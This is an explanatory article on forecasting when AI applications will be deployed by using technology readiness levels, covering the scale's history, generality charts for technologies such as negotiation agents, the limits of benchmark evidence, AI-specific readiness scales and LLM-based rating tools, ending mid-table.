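# Forecasting When AI Applications Will Be Deployed from Their Technology Readiness Levels

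## What readiness levels measure and why forecasters use them

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a rating, from 1 to 9, of how mature a technology is for a particular use. At level 1, researchers have observed only the basic principles. At level 9, a finished system has worked in real operation. NASA, the US space agency, devised the scale to keep track of space technology. Defence departments, research funders and companies have since adopted it for many other technologies, including artificial intelligence.

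Forecasters use technology readiness levels (TRLs) to help estimate when an AI application that works in the laboratory today will be in use. Benchmark scores are a poor guide to this. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) observed in *AI Watch* (2020) that AI moves from papers to products faster than non-digital fields do, but that a research breakthrough still does not directly produce a technology ready for real-world use. A TRL at least places the application on a scale that ends in use. Because the same scale covers both a translation system and a warehouse robot, a forecaster can also ask how long other technologies took to pass through the remaining levels.

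### The nine levels

Suppose a team wants to build software that reads chest X-rays and moves the urgent ones to the front of the radiologist's queue. The table follows this project up the scale. The level names come from the European Commission, and the kinds of evidence come mostly from *RAIL* (2026), by Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, which sets out what each level should mean for an AI system.

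| TRL | Name | The X-ray reader at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Researchers argue on paper that patterns in an image could reveal an urgent case. Nobody has run an experiment. |
| 2 | Technology concept formulated | The team has the idea of a sorting tool and tries it out on a few sample images. |
| 3 | Experimental proof of concept | A model beats earlier methods on a public collection of labelled X-rays. |
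| 4 | Technology validated in the lab | The model, the image feed and the queue display run together on the team's own machines. |
| 5 | Technology validated in a relevant environment | The software copes with ordinary hospital images, badly exposed ones included, and the team measures minutes saved as well as accuracy. |
| 6 | Technology demonstrated in a relevant environment | A prototype runs inside a replica of a hospital's imaging system while radiologists from outside the team look on. |
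| 7 | System prototype demonstration in an operational environment | The prototype ranks live X-rays in one hospital, perhaps silently, while the radiologists keep to their usual order. |
| 8 | System complete and qualified | The finished product passes its full set of tests and the medical regulator certifies it. |
| 9 | Actual system proven in an operational environment | Radiologists rely on it daily, and the supplier watches for falling accuracy and retrains the model when needed. |

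The levels differ mainly in the setting of the test. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), the second edition of the JRC study, groups levels 1 to 4 as laboratory work, 5 and 6 as work in realistic or simulated conditions, and 7 to 9 as real operation. A model that gets 99 percent of a public test set right is therefore still at level 3 if nobody has tried it on anything else. Vasquez and colleagues defend this emphasis on the grounds that written descriptions usually show where a test took place and that the setting tracks the remaining risk better than a performance score does.

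### From spacecraft to AI

Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, devised the first readiness scale in 1974. It had seven levels, which NASA did not formally define until 1989, and the agency adopted a nine-level scale during the 1990s, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. The old scale stopped at validation in space, so the new top levels covered the completed system and its record in service. Mankins (1995), in *Technology Readiness Levels*, defined each of the nine levels and gave a rough indication of its cost, with examples for most of them. One of his examples of level 9 was a new artificial intelligence tool going into service in mission control.

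The General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) did much to spread the scale through American defence. For its 1999 report *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes*, GAO asked the managers of 23 technologies what level each had reached when it went into a product. One anti-tank munition used technologies that were still at levels 2 and 3 when they were added, and its development cost then grew by 88 percent and its schedule slipped by 62 percent. Ford brought voice control and adaptive cruise control to level 8 before building them into a Jaguar, which had no delays or cost overruns. GAO advised the Department of Defense to wait until technologies reached roughly level 7 before committing to develop and produce a weapon.

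Twenty-three cases is a small sample. GAO also chose the companies for their success, and it attributed some of the problems in the weapons programmes to other causes, such as changes in funding. The pattern is still encouraging for forecasters, because low readiness levels at the start were associated with later delays.

The European Union adopted the nine levels for its research funding in 2014, with slightly reworded descriptions, and the JRC's two studies then applied them to AI. Vasquez and colleagues point to a growing literature arguing that the scale suits AI poorly because NASA designed it for deterministic hardware and software. An AI system depends on its data and can get worse unpredictably when field data differ from laboratory data. They also cite case studies by defence researchers in which commercially mature systems, at TRL 9, scored at the bottom of a stricter scale that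 accounted for AI-specific risks.

### What the numbers do not contain

The TRL scale is ordinal, meaning that its numbers only rank the levels. El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, remark that letters would do just as well. Nothing in the definitions makes the step from level 3 to level 4 equal to the step from level 7 to level 8 in time, money or effort, so forecasters cannot average TRLs, or estimate time by multiplying the difference between two levels by a fixed number of years per level.

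Ford's voice control, an early AI product, shows how uneven the steps between levels can be. According to GAO, the technology was somewhere between levels 3 and 5 for ten years, from 1983 until 1993, when Ford tied it to a specific car and it moved to levels 6 to 7. It reached level 8 two years later, in 1995, and level 9 about four years after that, on the 1999 Jaguar. It left the early levels because processors got faster, memory became cheap, and customers wanted more features and fewer distractions at the wheel. A forecaster could not have known from the 1992 rating that these changes were close.

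There have been attempts to put distances between the levels. El-Khoury and Kenley describe one from 2009, in which Conrow asked experts to compare the maturity of all 36 pairs of levels and fitted a curve to their answers:

adjusted TRL = 0.346 + 0.012 × TRL³

On this curve the step from level 3 to 4 is about 0.44 and the step from 7 to 8 is about 2.03, more than four times as large. El-Khoury and Kenley find the idea useful as a reminder that the gaps widen towards the top, but they doubt that the figures mean much. Maturity has several dimensions, and an expert's judgment that one level is two and a half times as mature as another does not indicate the odds of meeting a schedule. Ford needed only two years to get through part of the range where the curve's steps are largest.

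A second limit of TRLs is that they record what developers have already achieved, not how hard the remaining work will be. One technology at level 6 may have a long and costly development ahead of it, while another at level 2 has an easy one. *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty* (Mankins, 1998) proposed a companion scale for difficulty. It has five grades, each tied to the chance that a normal research effort will succeed: 99 percent for the easiest, then 90, 80 and 50, and 20 percent or less where the work needs a fundamental breakthrough. However, assigning a grade means guessing how future work will go, whereas a TRL is based on tests that have already taken place.

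GAO's *TRA Guide*, a 2020 handbook on readiness assessments, warns that an assessment does not measure a project's ability to meet its schedule. The defensible reason for still using the levels to forecast dates is modest. A technology at level 7 has fewer steps left than it had at level 3, and so fewer places to get stuck, however the numbers are interpreted.

### First deployment and wide use

A forecast of when people will use an AI system can refer to at least two milestones, first deployment and wide use. First deployment is the first routine use of a system with real users in its intended setting, and it corresponds to TRL 9. Wide use means that a stated, substantial share of the people or organisations that could use the system do so. For the X-ray reader, first deployment might be one hospital where radiologists work with the tool every day, and wide use might be half the hospitals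 in the country. The time between the two is the deployment lag. Forecasters who agree on every fact can still give dates many years apart if one is predicting first deployment and the other is predicting wide use.

Loose descriptions of level 9 encourage this confusion. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues at one point describe it as full deployment on the market, although their definition requires only that the system work under operational conditions. Mankins says a system reaches level 9 at about the end of the last bug fixes, for instance 30 days after launch. Vasquez and colleagues require more for AI, and place a supplier who has launched a system but does not monitor it for changes in the data at only level 8.

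A high readiness level does not guarantee that anyone will buy the technology. GAO reports that the Jaguar team turned down a night-vision system at TRL 8 because it missed its cost target. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues leave deployment costs, regulatory delay and social acceptance out of their ratings, so a forecaster has to account for them separately. They add that a system may not stay at level 9, since general use may expose a safety flaw that forces its withdrawal. Improvements to a system are rated separately. According to Mankins, a new engine for an existing launch vehicle starts again lower on the scale, and the same reasoning would apply to an X-ray reader rebuilt around a new kind of model.

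### Base rates, medians and skew

A readiness level contains no dates, so forecasters have to estimate them from how other technologies progressed. For this they use a base rate, which is how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of comparable past cases. NASA cites the chevron nozzle, a saw-toothed edge that makes jet engines quieter, which went from basic concept to commercial aircraft in about seven years. One case is not enough for a base rate, especially one that a NASA manager singled out as an almost meteoric rise, so the forecaster needs a set of cases that includes slow ones.

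The times technologies take to move from one readiness level to the next tend to be skewed, meaning that most are short and a few are very long. For example, most of the 19 NASA aeronautical technologies that El-Khoury and Kenley work with took a year or less to move from level 5 to level 6, but tiltrotor technology, the basis of the V-22 Osprey aircraft, took 22 years.

The mean of the 19 times is about two and a half years, but it drops to 1.4 years without the tiltrotor. The median is one year with or without it, which is why El-Khoury and Kenley recommend the median for small, skewed samples. But half the cases take at least as long as the median, and some take far longer, so a forecast that gives only the median doesn't show the risk of a very long wait.

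The sample also leaves out technologies that failed along the way, so all 19 reached level 6 or level 9. The figures therefore measure how fast successful technologies moved and can't be used to estimate how many stalled. A forecaster who uses them to predict the progress of any technology now at level 5 will be too optimistic.

### The four steps of a readiness forecast

The forecaster first defines what the application does, for whom, and in how wide a range of conditions. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of driverless trains, which may be ready for a subway line but not for the general railway. They plot such differences on charts of readiness against generality. The forecast assumes that the definition stays the same throughout, so that a readiness level for subway trains isn't used to predict when driverless trains will run on the general railway.

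Rating a technology's readiness assumes that the evidence an outsider can find matches its true state, but company announcements or a good demonstration video can easily mislead. As one safeguard, Vasquez and colleagues' scheme gives a system the level of its least ready essential part. For example, a mature image viewer does not raise the rating of an X-ray reader whose model has only been run on public test images.

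To convert the level into time, the forecaster takes a median and a range from the base rate for the remaining steps. This assumes that past cases resemble the new one and that technologies pass through the levels in order. The second assumption is questionable. El-Khoury and Kenley expect every technology to make all eight transitions, but Mankins says that some never go through a level 6 or level 7 demonstration. Machine learning projects also move backwards, and Vasquez and colleagues describe a version of the scale that allows "switchbacks" to lower levels. The conversion needs only a spread of durations for each step, so the level numbers do not have to behave as quantities.

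The last step is to correct for factors that the scale and the past cases leave out, such as regulation, cost, or a general-purpose model that advances many applications at once. The forecaster assumes that these factors can be identified and their effects estimated, and that the base rate does not already include them. The second assumption is easy to get wrong. If the past cases come from aviation, their timelines already include years of safety certification, so adding a full allowance for medical regulation would count some of that delay twice.

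## Defining the application and how general it must be

Most names for AI technologies are too broad to have a single readiness level, so a forecast has to specify which version of the technology it covers. "Speech recognition", for example, covers both a doll that responds to a few spoken words and a system that transcribes a noisy meeting and notes who said what. Shops sold such dolls in the 1980s, but Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) still placed the meeting transcriber somewhere between TRL 3 and TRL 7 in *Revisiting Technology Readiness Levels for relevant Artificial Intelligence technologies*.

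Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence*, worked out a method for the JRC that settles this before any rating takes place. They also published it as a journal article, *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* (2021), and the 2022 study extended it from 12 technologies to 16. It has four steps:

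1. Name the technology, the category of AI it belongs to, and its scope.
2. Define its generality levels, from the narrowest useful version to the broadest.
3. Gather evidence from research papers and products for the TRL reached at each generality level.
4. Plot the results on a chart, and use the chart to judge the present state of the technology and where it may go next.

### The seven categories

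The categories follow the main research areas of AI, so they are too broad to rate. The method instead rates the application categories within them, such as speech recognition. The JRC calls these application categories "technologies."

| Category | What it covers | Technologies rated in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge representation and reasoning | Drawing conclusions from stored knowledge | Expert systems |
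| Learning | Improving with experience | Recommender systems, learning by demonstration, generation of images and sound |
| Communication | Handling human language | Machine translation, speech recognition, large multi-modal models |
| Perception | Interpreting data from cameras and other sensors | Facial recognition, text recognition |
| Planning | Choosing and scheduling actions | Transport scheduling |
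| Physical interaction | Robots that move and act in the world | Self-driving cars, home cleaning robots, logistics robots, inspection and maintenance robots |
| Social and collaborative intelligence | Dealing with other agents, human or artificial | Negotiation agents |

Virtual assistants, the sixteenth technology, draw on several categories. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use the categories mainly to get a balanced sample, and they expect different categories would lead to similar conclusions. For someone forecasting a single application, the category matters much less than the next step.

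### Generality levels and the chart

A generality level is the range of tasks and conditions a system must handle to count as the technology. Each level must include everything in the level below it. For the X-ray reader, the narrowest level might cover adult chest images from one make of scanner, a broader one adult chest images from any scanner, and the broadest any X-ray of any patient. A chest reader and a dental reader do not form a series like this, because neither can do the other's job, so a forecaster would have to rate them separately.

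The nesting guards against a false impression of progress. Dozens of special-purpose tools could reach TRL 9 and together cover a whole field without anyone having built a general system.

Ordering the levels takes judgment because a system can be general in more than one way. It may cover many situations, or it may keep working in bad conditions, such as when a recording is noisy. The situations themselves can vary in several ways, such as vocabulary size and number of languages in speech recognition. The method combines all these kinds of generality into one ranking. No standard scale of generality covers every technology, so Martínez-Plumed and colleagues mostly derive the levels from each technology's history and use an established scale where they find one.

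A readiness-versus-generality chart has generality levels on the horizontal axis and TRLs on the vertical axis. Each point shows the highest TRL that any team or company has reached at that generality level, on the grounds that competitors soon copy digital technology. The points usually fall from left to right because narrow versions mature first. Lines join the points into a curve, but both axes only rank levels, so the lines between the points have no meaning.

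Machine translation shows why the second axis is necessary. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues adopted a five-level generality scale from the translation literature. At level 1 a human translates with the help of software, at level 2 the software translates and a human corrects the text, and at level 3 the software works alone but the quality is low. They rated all three at TRL 9. They rated level 4, high-quality automatic translation in a restricted domain, at TRL 1 to 3, and level 5, which removes the restriction, at TRL 1. These ratings predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they illustrate the method but not what translation software can do now.

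The statement "machine translation is at TRL 7" doesn't fit any of the versions on this chart. Seven is too low for the three that people were already using and too high for the two that were still in research. A forecaster who accepted the statement would estimate how long the last two readiness levels will take, but rough automatic translation has already completed them, and literary translation has much more work left than those two levels.

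The borrowed scale is also flawed, as its users admit. Its lower levels differ both in how much the human does and in how good the result is, and only the step from level 4 to level 5 widens the range of texts. Moving a forecast from level 2 to level 3 therefore changes the required quality as well as removing the human.

Vasquez and colleagues agree that a readiness rating is ill-defined until someone specifies the scope, but they don't use generality as a second axis. They treat it as a rule for anchoring the rating, because their classifier has to produce a single label. A forecast also needs one version and one rating. The full chart is still worth drawing first, because it shows the chosen version beside narrower ones and makes it harder to mistake one version's results for another's.

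### An example: negotiation agents

A negotiation agent is software that tries to reach an agreement, such as a sale, with other parties. Many products only advise a human negotiator. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues leave those out and assume full autonomy, so that the chart does not need a third axis for the amount of human help. People may set the agent's goals and supervise it, but the agent makes the deals itself, like a program that trades shares overnight.

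At generality level 1, the trading rules are fixed, and the agent can do well by taking the best action available at each moment. It can ignore the other parties or assume that they behave much as it does. Examples include bots that trade stocks, currencies and cryptocurrencies, and programs that bid in the closing moments of an online auction. The rating is TRL 9 because these agents are in routine use, even though many consist of a few handwritten rules and hardly need AI, and it is doubtful whether the trading bots make money for their owners.

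Generality level 2 keeps the assumption that all parties behave alike and are perfectly rational, but the rules become complex and may change. Deadlocks are common, and an agent that always takes the best immediate option can end up with a poor deal when a better one was available. The agent also has to find out what its owner wants, which specialists still described as a challenge in 2017. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated this version at TRL 3 to 5, between an experiment and a test under realistic conditions. Their evidence was research on finding out what owners want, some patents for trade between companies, and applications such as sharing out computing resources.

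At generality level 3, the other parties differ from one another. Some are human, and they may be erratic or malicious or change their goals. An agent might have to persuade, form alliances or detect a bluff, which requires some model of what the others believe and want. Researchers had tried this in simulations and games but had no evidence that it worked in general settings, so the rating was TRL 1 to 3. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues expected this level to take a long time to reach high readiness. All three ratings are the same as in the 2020 edition.

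So the question "When will AI agents negotiate for us?" had three answers in 2022, depending on how the application was defined: they already did, they were in the laboratory, or they were little more than an idea.

The levels also leave a gap. Only the rules get harder from level 1 to level 2, and only the partners become more difficult from level 2 to level 3. An agent that haggles with human shopkeepers over a single price faces simple rules but difficult partners, so no level describes it and a forecaster could not take its rating from the chart. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues do say that level 3 covers a wide spectrum and that later work could refine it.

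### Steep and flat curves

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also use the shape of the curve to help forecast progress. The curve is steep for learning by demonstration, in which software picks up a task from examples of someone doing it. They rated this software TRL 9 when it had thousands of examples from one domain. They gave the same rating to software that had only a few examples but came with built-in knowledge of the domain, such as Microsoft Excel's Flash Fill, which works out a formula from a few filled-in cells. The rating fell to TRL 2 for software that could learn a task in any domain from a few examples. They take such a steep drop to mean that the broader version needs new fundamental research, which tends to be slow.

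They consider a flat curve more promising, because the basic ideas seem to be in place already. If the curve stays at middling TRLs throughout, safety, usability or public expectations may be holding the technology back. Their argument assumes, plausibly, that raising a benchmark score from 70 to 80 percent usually just takes time, whereas going from TRL 1 to TRL 7 often takes more than steady improvement.

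They qualify this reading in two ways. A flat curve that never reaches TRL 9 can also be a bad sign, since without a product there may be no industry to pay for further work. Self-driving cars are an exception, because rich manufacturers existed long before the technology. A cliff also need not mean a long wait, since large technology companies sometimes turn a new technique at a low TRL into a working product in less than a year.

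The most serious qualification is that the shape depends on how the analyst divides the horizontal axis. Splitting one generality level into two or three can turn a steep drop into a series of smaller steps, even though the technology has not changed. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concede this but see a benefit in it, because smaller steps give researchers and companies attainable goals. However, an analyst can also make a technology look more promising by adding levels.

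Their own labels show how imprecise the reading is. In the table below, the "largest drop" is the greatest fall in TRL between neighbouring generality levels, using the top of each range. It describes the curve's shape and does not measure time or effort.

| Technology and edition | TRLs, from narrowest to broadest version | Largest drop | Their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by demonstration, 2022 | 9, 9, 2 | 7 | Steep |
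| Facial recognition, 2020 | 9, 7–9, 1–3 | 6 | Flat |
| Negotiation agents, 2022 | 9, 3–5, 1–3 | 4 | Steep |
| Facial recognition, 2022 | 9, 9, 5–9, 3–5, 1–4 | 4 | Flat |
| Text recognition, 2022 | 9, 9, 5–9, 2–6 | 3 | Steep |
| Recommender systems, 2022 | 9, 9, 2–6, 2–4 | 3 | Flat |

The "steep" and "flat" labels do not match the size of the drops in readiness. Text recognition was at least as mature as recommender systems at every generality level, yet it is labelled steep and recommender systems are labelled flat. The caption of the text recognition chart gives lower ratings than the discussion beside it, which may explain that case, but not why facial recognition was labelled flat in 2020 with a drop of six readiness levels. Using the lowest rating in each range does not resolve the mismatch either, because recommender systems would then drop by seven.

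Facial recognition also shows how changing the levels of generality makes charts hard to compare. The 2020 edition had three levels, the last of which combined bad lighting, odd angles, partly hidden faces and differences of race and sex, all at TRL 1 to 3. The 2022 edition moved most of the lighting and angle problems into their own level, at TRL 5 to 9. Accuracy across demographic groups became another level. The fifth was recognising people in medical masks, which few people had considered before the pandemic. The largest drop in TRL shrank from six to four. Some of that may be real progress, but comparing the two charts doesn't show how much.

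The chart remains useful for seeing which versions of a technology people already use and which exist only in the laboratory. Its slope is weak evidence about dates, so a forecaster still needs base rates to estimate them.

### How funding rewards narrow versions

Research funders can push developers towards the left of the chart. Many European Union calls for proposals set a TRL for projects to reach. As Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out, the easiest way to comply is to narrow the problem. A team can pick one domain where its techniques work and add adjustments that are useless anywhere else. It can then truthfully report a high TRL, but for something much narrower than the funder intended. Some calls even encourage applicants to demonstrate their technology in a single domain of their choice.

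This makes sense if the aim is to finish the project with a product. It is more harmful in programmes meant to produce new kinds of technology, because the result may not carry over to other domains. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues do not count how many projects have done this, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the incentive is still a good reason to be careful with TRLs in project reports. For example, if a team reports that its negotiation agent has reached TRL 7, the forecaster should check who the agent was negotiating with.

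Narrow versions also get more publicity. AlphaGo, the program that beat a human master at the board game Go, attracted more attention than the later papers that extended its techniques to other board games and removed the need for human knowledge of the game.

Asking for as much generality as possible does not solve the problem, because projects then move towards goals such as "human-level machine intelligence". Martínez-Plumed and colleagues reject such goals because nobody can properly evaluate them.

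### Writing a definition that can be forecast

The difficulties above suggest some rules for the definition:

- Name a task and its result. "Machine translation" is a field of work, while "translating patient leaflets from English into Polish" is a task.
- Say what people still do. A tool that drafts offers for a human buyer and an agent that closes the deal are different applications and may arrive years apart.
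- List the conditions the system must cope with, including the other people or systems involved, and avoid words such as "any" and "all". Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that they could not make a solid estimate for cars that drive under unlimited conditions, and they settled for the conditions a typical driver handles.
- Set a standard of performance that an outsider could check. "High quality" leaves room for argument after the fact.
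- State whether the forecast concerns first deployment or wide use, and what evidence would settle it.
- Write down the next narrower and next broader versions, and then leave all three alone. If the definition has to change later, make a new forecast.

"AI will be able to negotiate business deals" would be a bad definition because two forecasters could interpret it differently and both claim to have been right. One could say that trading bots met it decades ago, while the other could say that it requires software that can handle a hostile takeover.

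A better definition would be: "A software agent buys office supplies for a company other than its developer by agreeing on price and delivery date, in writing, with human sales staff. The company sets the budget and the shopping list, but no employee approves individual offers or any final deal below 5,000 euros. The agent handles at least 100 orders a month for three months in a row, and pays on average no more than the company's human buyers paid for the same goods a year earlier."

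This describes a first deployment, and the company's purchasing records would show whether it has happened. The next narrower version might negotiate only with suppliers' software, and the next broader one might also negotiate warranties and late-delivery penalties. Like the haggling agent, the application as defined combines simple rules with human partners, so none of the 2022 ratings for negotiation agents applies to it, and the forecaster has to rate it on its own evidence.

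## Assigning today's readiness level

A forecaster rates an application by finding the most demanding setting in which someone has shown it working, and then checking for known problems that should lower the rating. GAO's *Appendix VIII*, a guide to readiness levels, bases the levels on demonstrations of capability, so plans, such as a supplier's intention to start a hospital trial next spring, do not raise the rating.

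### What earns each level

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rated their 16 technologies with a rubric they adapted from US Air Force Research Laboratory material. For each level, the rubric has a question, a short description and a list of typical signs. The table condenses it.

| TRL | Where the system has worked | Typical signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On paper | A research hypothesis, or mathematics that software might one day carry out |
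| 2 | On a researcher's desktop | Experiments on synthetic data; separate parts work, but nobody has seriously tried to join them |
| 3 | In an academic laboratory | Agreed measures of performance; experiments on small, representative data sets |
| 4 | In a controlled laboratory | Full-scale problems; makeshift connections between the parts; known user requirements |
| 5 | In a laboratory altered to resemble the place of use | A settled software architecture; modules that work together and have passed tests for bugs |
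| 6 | In a realistic setting outside the laboratory | A prototype that handles large, realistic problems and connects partly with existing systems |
| 7 | In real operating conditions, though perhaps on different equipment | A successful field test; connections that hold up under stress and abnormal conditions |
| 8 | In its final form, under expected conditions | Thoroughly debugged software; certificates and licences from regulators |
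| 9 | In actual use | An installed system that does its intended job |

The setting usually decides the level, although neighbouring levels can share a setting. Levels 3 and 4 both describe laboratory work on representative data, but at level 4 the team has also joined the parts into a system that runs.

The boundary between levels 6 and 7 is less clear, because a prototype shown in an "actual or simulated operational environment" is a sign of level 7, but simulated operation also appears under level 6. A robot that has only worked in a mock warehouse could therefore get either rating. Level 6 is the better choice, because Martínez-Plumed and colleagues reserve levels 7 to 9 for real operation. The rubric also doesn't specify how many of the signs a system must show. When unsure between two neighbouring levels, Vasquez and colleagues choose the lower one.

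Software can pass a test on real data without having been used in practice. *Validating Digital Scribes*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, separates tests on synthetic data from tests on recordings of real consultations. Recordings are better evidence because real patients interrupt and change the subject. However, the review counts a test on recordings as clinical validation even if no doctor used the software live. A test on recordings fits level 5 and a trial during consultations fits level 7, so a forecaster who reads that a scribe has passed "clinical validation" still has to find out which kind of test it was.

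Patent counts and sales figures can help fill gaps, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues considered them insufficient on their own, partly because they describe the past.

### Why a benchmark score is weak evidence

A benchmark is a standard set of test cases that developers use to compare their systems. Because benchmark scores are easy to find and look precise, it is tempting to substitute them for evidence about real-world use.

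Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that scores 70 percent on a benchmark. That might be good enough for some purposes and suggest TRL 7. But most of the errors could fall on one kind of image. If noisy pictures make up 30 percent of the test, a system could score 70 percent by getting every clear picture right and every noisy one wrong. It might then be at TRL 7 for clear pictures but at a much lower level for an application that has to handle noisy ones.

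They suggest requiring a much higher score, such as 99 percent, before a benchmark counts towards a level. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a test for the X-ray reader contains 10,000 images, of which 80 show a collapsed lung. A model that misses all 80 and gets everything else right scores 99.2 percent, although collapsed lungs are among the most important cases for the tool to find. The forecaster should look for separate results for each important kind of case and check how many cases each result is based on.

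Developers may also tune a system to the benchmark. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that such a system could appear to be at TRL 7 but never reach TRL 9, because it has learned the benchmark and not the real problem.

Researchers disagree about how high a level a benchmark can support. Vasquez and colleagues place success on a public benchmark at level 3. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues think some benchmarks match level 5 or 6, and those for self-driving cars could count as level 7. They also think some contests on the website Kaggle give evidence for level 8, because the contests use real cases and the winning models could go straight into use. They leave matching benchmarks to levels systematically for later work.

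Part of the gap comes from the tests, since a contest built on a company's live problem is more realistic than a public research dataset. Even so, level 8 is hard to defend, because a model that wins a contest on hospital images has not run inside a hospital's systems or received a certificate, and the rubric lists both as evidence at level 8 or below. A cautious forecaster would allow level 3 for a good benchmark score, and perhaps level 5 if the test used fresh data from the intended setting and measured something users care about. Higher levels need a test of the whole system.

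### Scales designed for AI

The rubric comes from general engineering and contains little about training data or unfamiliar inputs. Browne and Bailey (2025) point out in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that an AI model can reach TRL 7 and still fail on inputs unlike those in its training data. Several researchers have therefore written scales specifically for AI.

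*Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin and Renard, 2020) proposed a readiness scale for machine learning projects. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) developed it into the Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL), which run from 0 to 9. A project moves up only after a review. At level 0 the head of the research team is the only reviewer, while later reviews include people from several disciplines. The team also keeps a "TRL Card" for each project and adds to it at each level. The card records facts such as who owns the project, along with team knowledge that might otherwise go unrecorded.

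The MLTRL scale includes formal steps backwards, the "switchbacks" mentioned earlier. Reviewers may send a project back to a lower level, and a deployed system may drop when its developers rework part of it. A rating therefore needs a date and a version number, because a supplier may have replaced the model since the trial that earned the system its level 7 rating.

The numbers on this scale do not match ordinary TRLs. In Vasquez and colleagues' comparison, MLTRL levels 0 to 5 correspond to TRLs 1 to 6, levels 6 and 7 both correspond to TRL 7, and only levels 8 and 9 mean the same on both scales. A forecaster who copies "level 4" from a project's card as TRL 4 underrates the project by one level. Outsiders also rarely see the internal documents that an MLTRL rating depends on.

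Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024), in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*, wrote a stricter scale for national security. It adds five criteria:

- Alignment: the system behaves as its commanders intend and stays within legal and ethical limits.
- Justified confidence: test results, including tests under stress, support trust in the system.
- Governance: someone oversees the system throughout its life and can stop it if it misbehaves.
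- Data readiness: the training and test data cover the conditions of use.
- Human readiness: operators know how to use the system and when to doubt it.

A system has to meet a minimum standard for each type of readiness. For example, Browne and Bailey would give a drone's vision model low data readiness for winter operations if its developers had trained it only on summer images, even if the drone did well in a July demonstration flight.

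As mentioned earlier, Vasquez and colleagues say that commercial systems at TRL 9 can score as low as 1 on this scale. However, Browne and colleagues rated systems that they describe as hypothetical. The result illustrates how far the two scales can diverge, but it includes no estimate of how many real products would score that low.

A low score is also of limited use in forecasting first deployment. A system at TRL 9 is already in use, so a score of 1 means that its users have accepted risks a stricter buyer would refuse, not that deployment is years away. Browne and Bailey allow for deployment with a known shortfall when the need is urgent. For a buyer who enforces the five criteria, each unmet criterion is remaining work. For other buyers, a low score is mainly a warning that the system may not stay in use.

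The criteria also leave room for judgment. Browne and Bailey set no general limit on errors, because an error rate tolerable in an advisory tool may be unacceptable in a weapon. Low human readiness is normal early in a project, since operators often can't finish their training until they have the real system or a good simulator.

### Taking the minimum

Vasquez and colleagues' Unified AI Readiness Level, published in August 2026, combines the JRC's levels with MLTRL and with a 2019 framework by Eljasik-Swoboda, Rathgeber and Hasenauer. It shares the abbreviation AIRL with Browne and colleagues' scale, so a forecaster who finds an "AIRL 4" should check which scale it refers to.

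The rating starts from the most advanced setting in which the system has worked. Known problems then put a ceiling, or cap, on it:

level = min(demonstrated level, six caps for known gaps, regulatory cap)

The six caps concern the definition of the task, access to data, data quality, the legality of using the data, expert knowledge, and the choice and testing of the algorithm. Each cap is 9 if there is no known gap in that area, and 6 or 4 if there is one, depending on how serious the gap is. The regulatory cap is 7 for a system in a regulated field without a stated certificate, and 9 otherwise.

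Suppose that the X-ray reader has ranked live images in one hospital, which is evidence for level 7. The supplier admits that it does not know whether it had the right to train the model on patients' images, so the legality cap is 4. Medicine is a regulated field and the product has no certificate, so the regulatory cap is 7. No other gaps are known. The result is

min(7, 9, 9, 9, 4, 9, 9, 7) = 4

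If lawyers then confirm that the supplier had the right to use the images, the legality cap rises to 9 and the rating jumps from 4 to 7 in a day. A certificate would raise the regulatory cap to 9, but the rating would stay at 7 until the finished product had also passed all its tests.

A forecaster who saw only the final "4" might add the usual time for a technology to get from level 4 to level 7, although the engineers had already done that work. It is better to record both levels and the reason for the cap, as in "demonstrated at 7, capped at 4 by a legal question". The forecaster can then separately estimate how long the legal question will take to resolve and judge whether the answer might force the supplier to retrain the model.

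Another weakness is that a gap lowers the rating only if the description states it. Vasquez and colleagues chose this rule because their classifier sees only a written description of the project, but it gives a supplier who admits to a problem a lower rating than one who hides it. A forecaster working from company announcements could calculate the level twice, once assuming that undisclosed matters are not problems and once capping the level at 6 if any important matter is undisclosed. The X-ray reader would be at level 6 to 7 if the legal question were settled but nothing had been published about data quality.

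A widely used AI model does not raise the rating of a system that contains it, just as the mature image viewer mentioned earlier does not. An X-ray reader built on a language model with millions of users is still rated on its own readiness.

### Using software to rate projects

Rating by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. According to Vasquez and colleagues, Betancourt and colleagues built an assistant in 2025 by training two language models, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, on about 2,500 examples related to readiness levels. Users describe their project in conversation and the assistant estimates its TRL. On eight real prototypes, it matched the experts' rating for four and was one level off for three others.

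That amounts to four exact matches, three near misses and one larger error. With so few cases, the true rate of exact matches could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 84 percent. Both models also date from 2023, so the test is a poor guide to what current models could do.

Vasquez and colleagues' own classifier, RAIL, divides the work among several copies of a language model. One copy judges the setting in which the system worked. Six others each check one area for gaps and must quote the passage that justifies any cap on the readiness level. These six work without access to one another's answers. Ordinary code then takes the minimum, and a final copy reviews the result and can lower it but not raise it.

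RAIL was tested on ten master's and doctoral theses from one Mexican institute, mostly about robotics and computer vision. For comparison, the model RAIL uses, Qwen3-32B, also rated each thesis in a single step under three different scales. The averages below are only rough summaries, since readiness levels are ranks.

| Scale | Method | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TRL | Single step | 4.7 | 4–6 |
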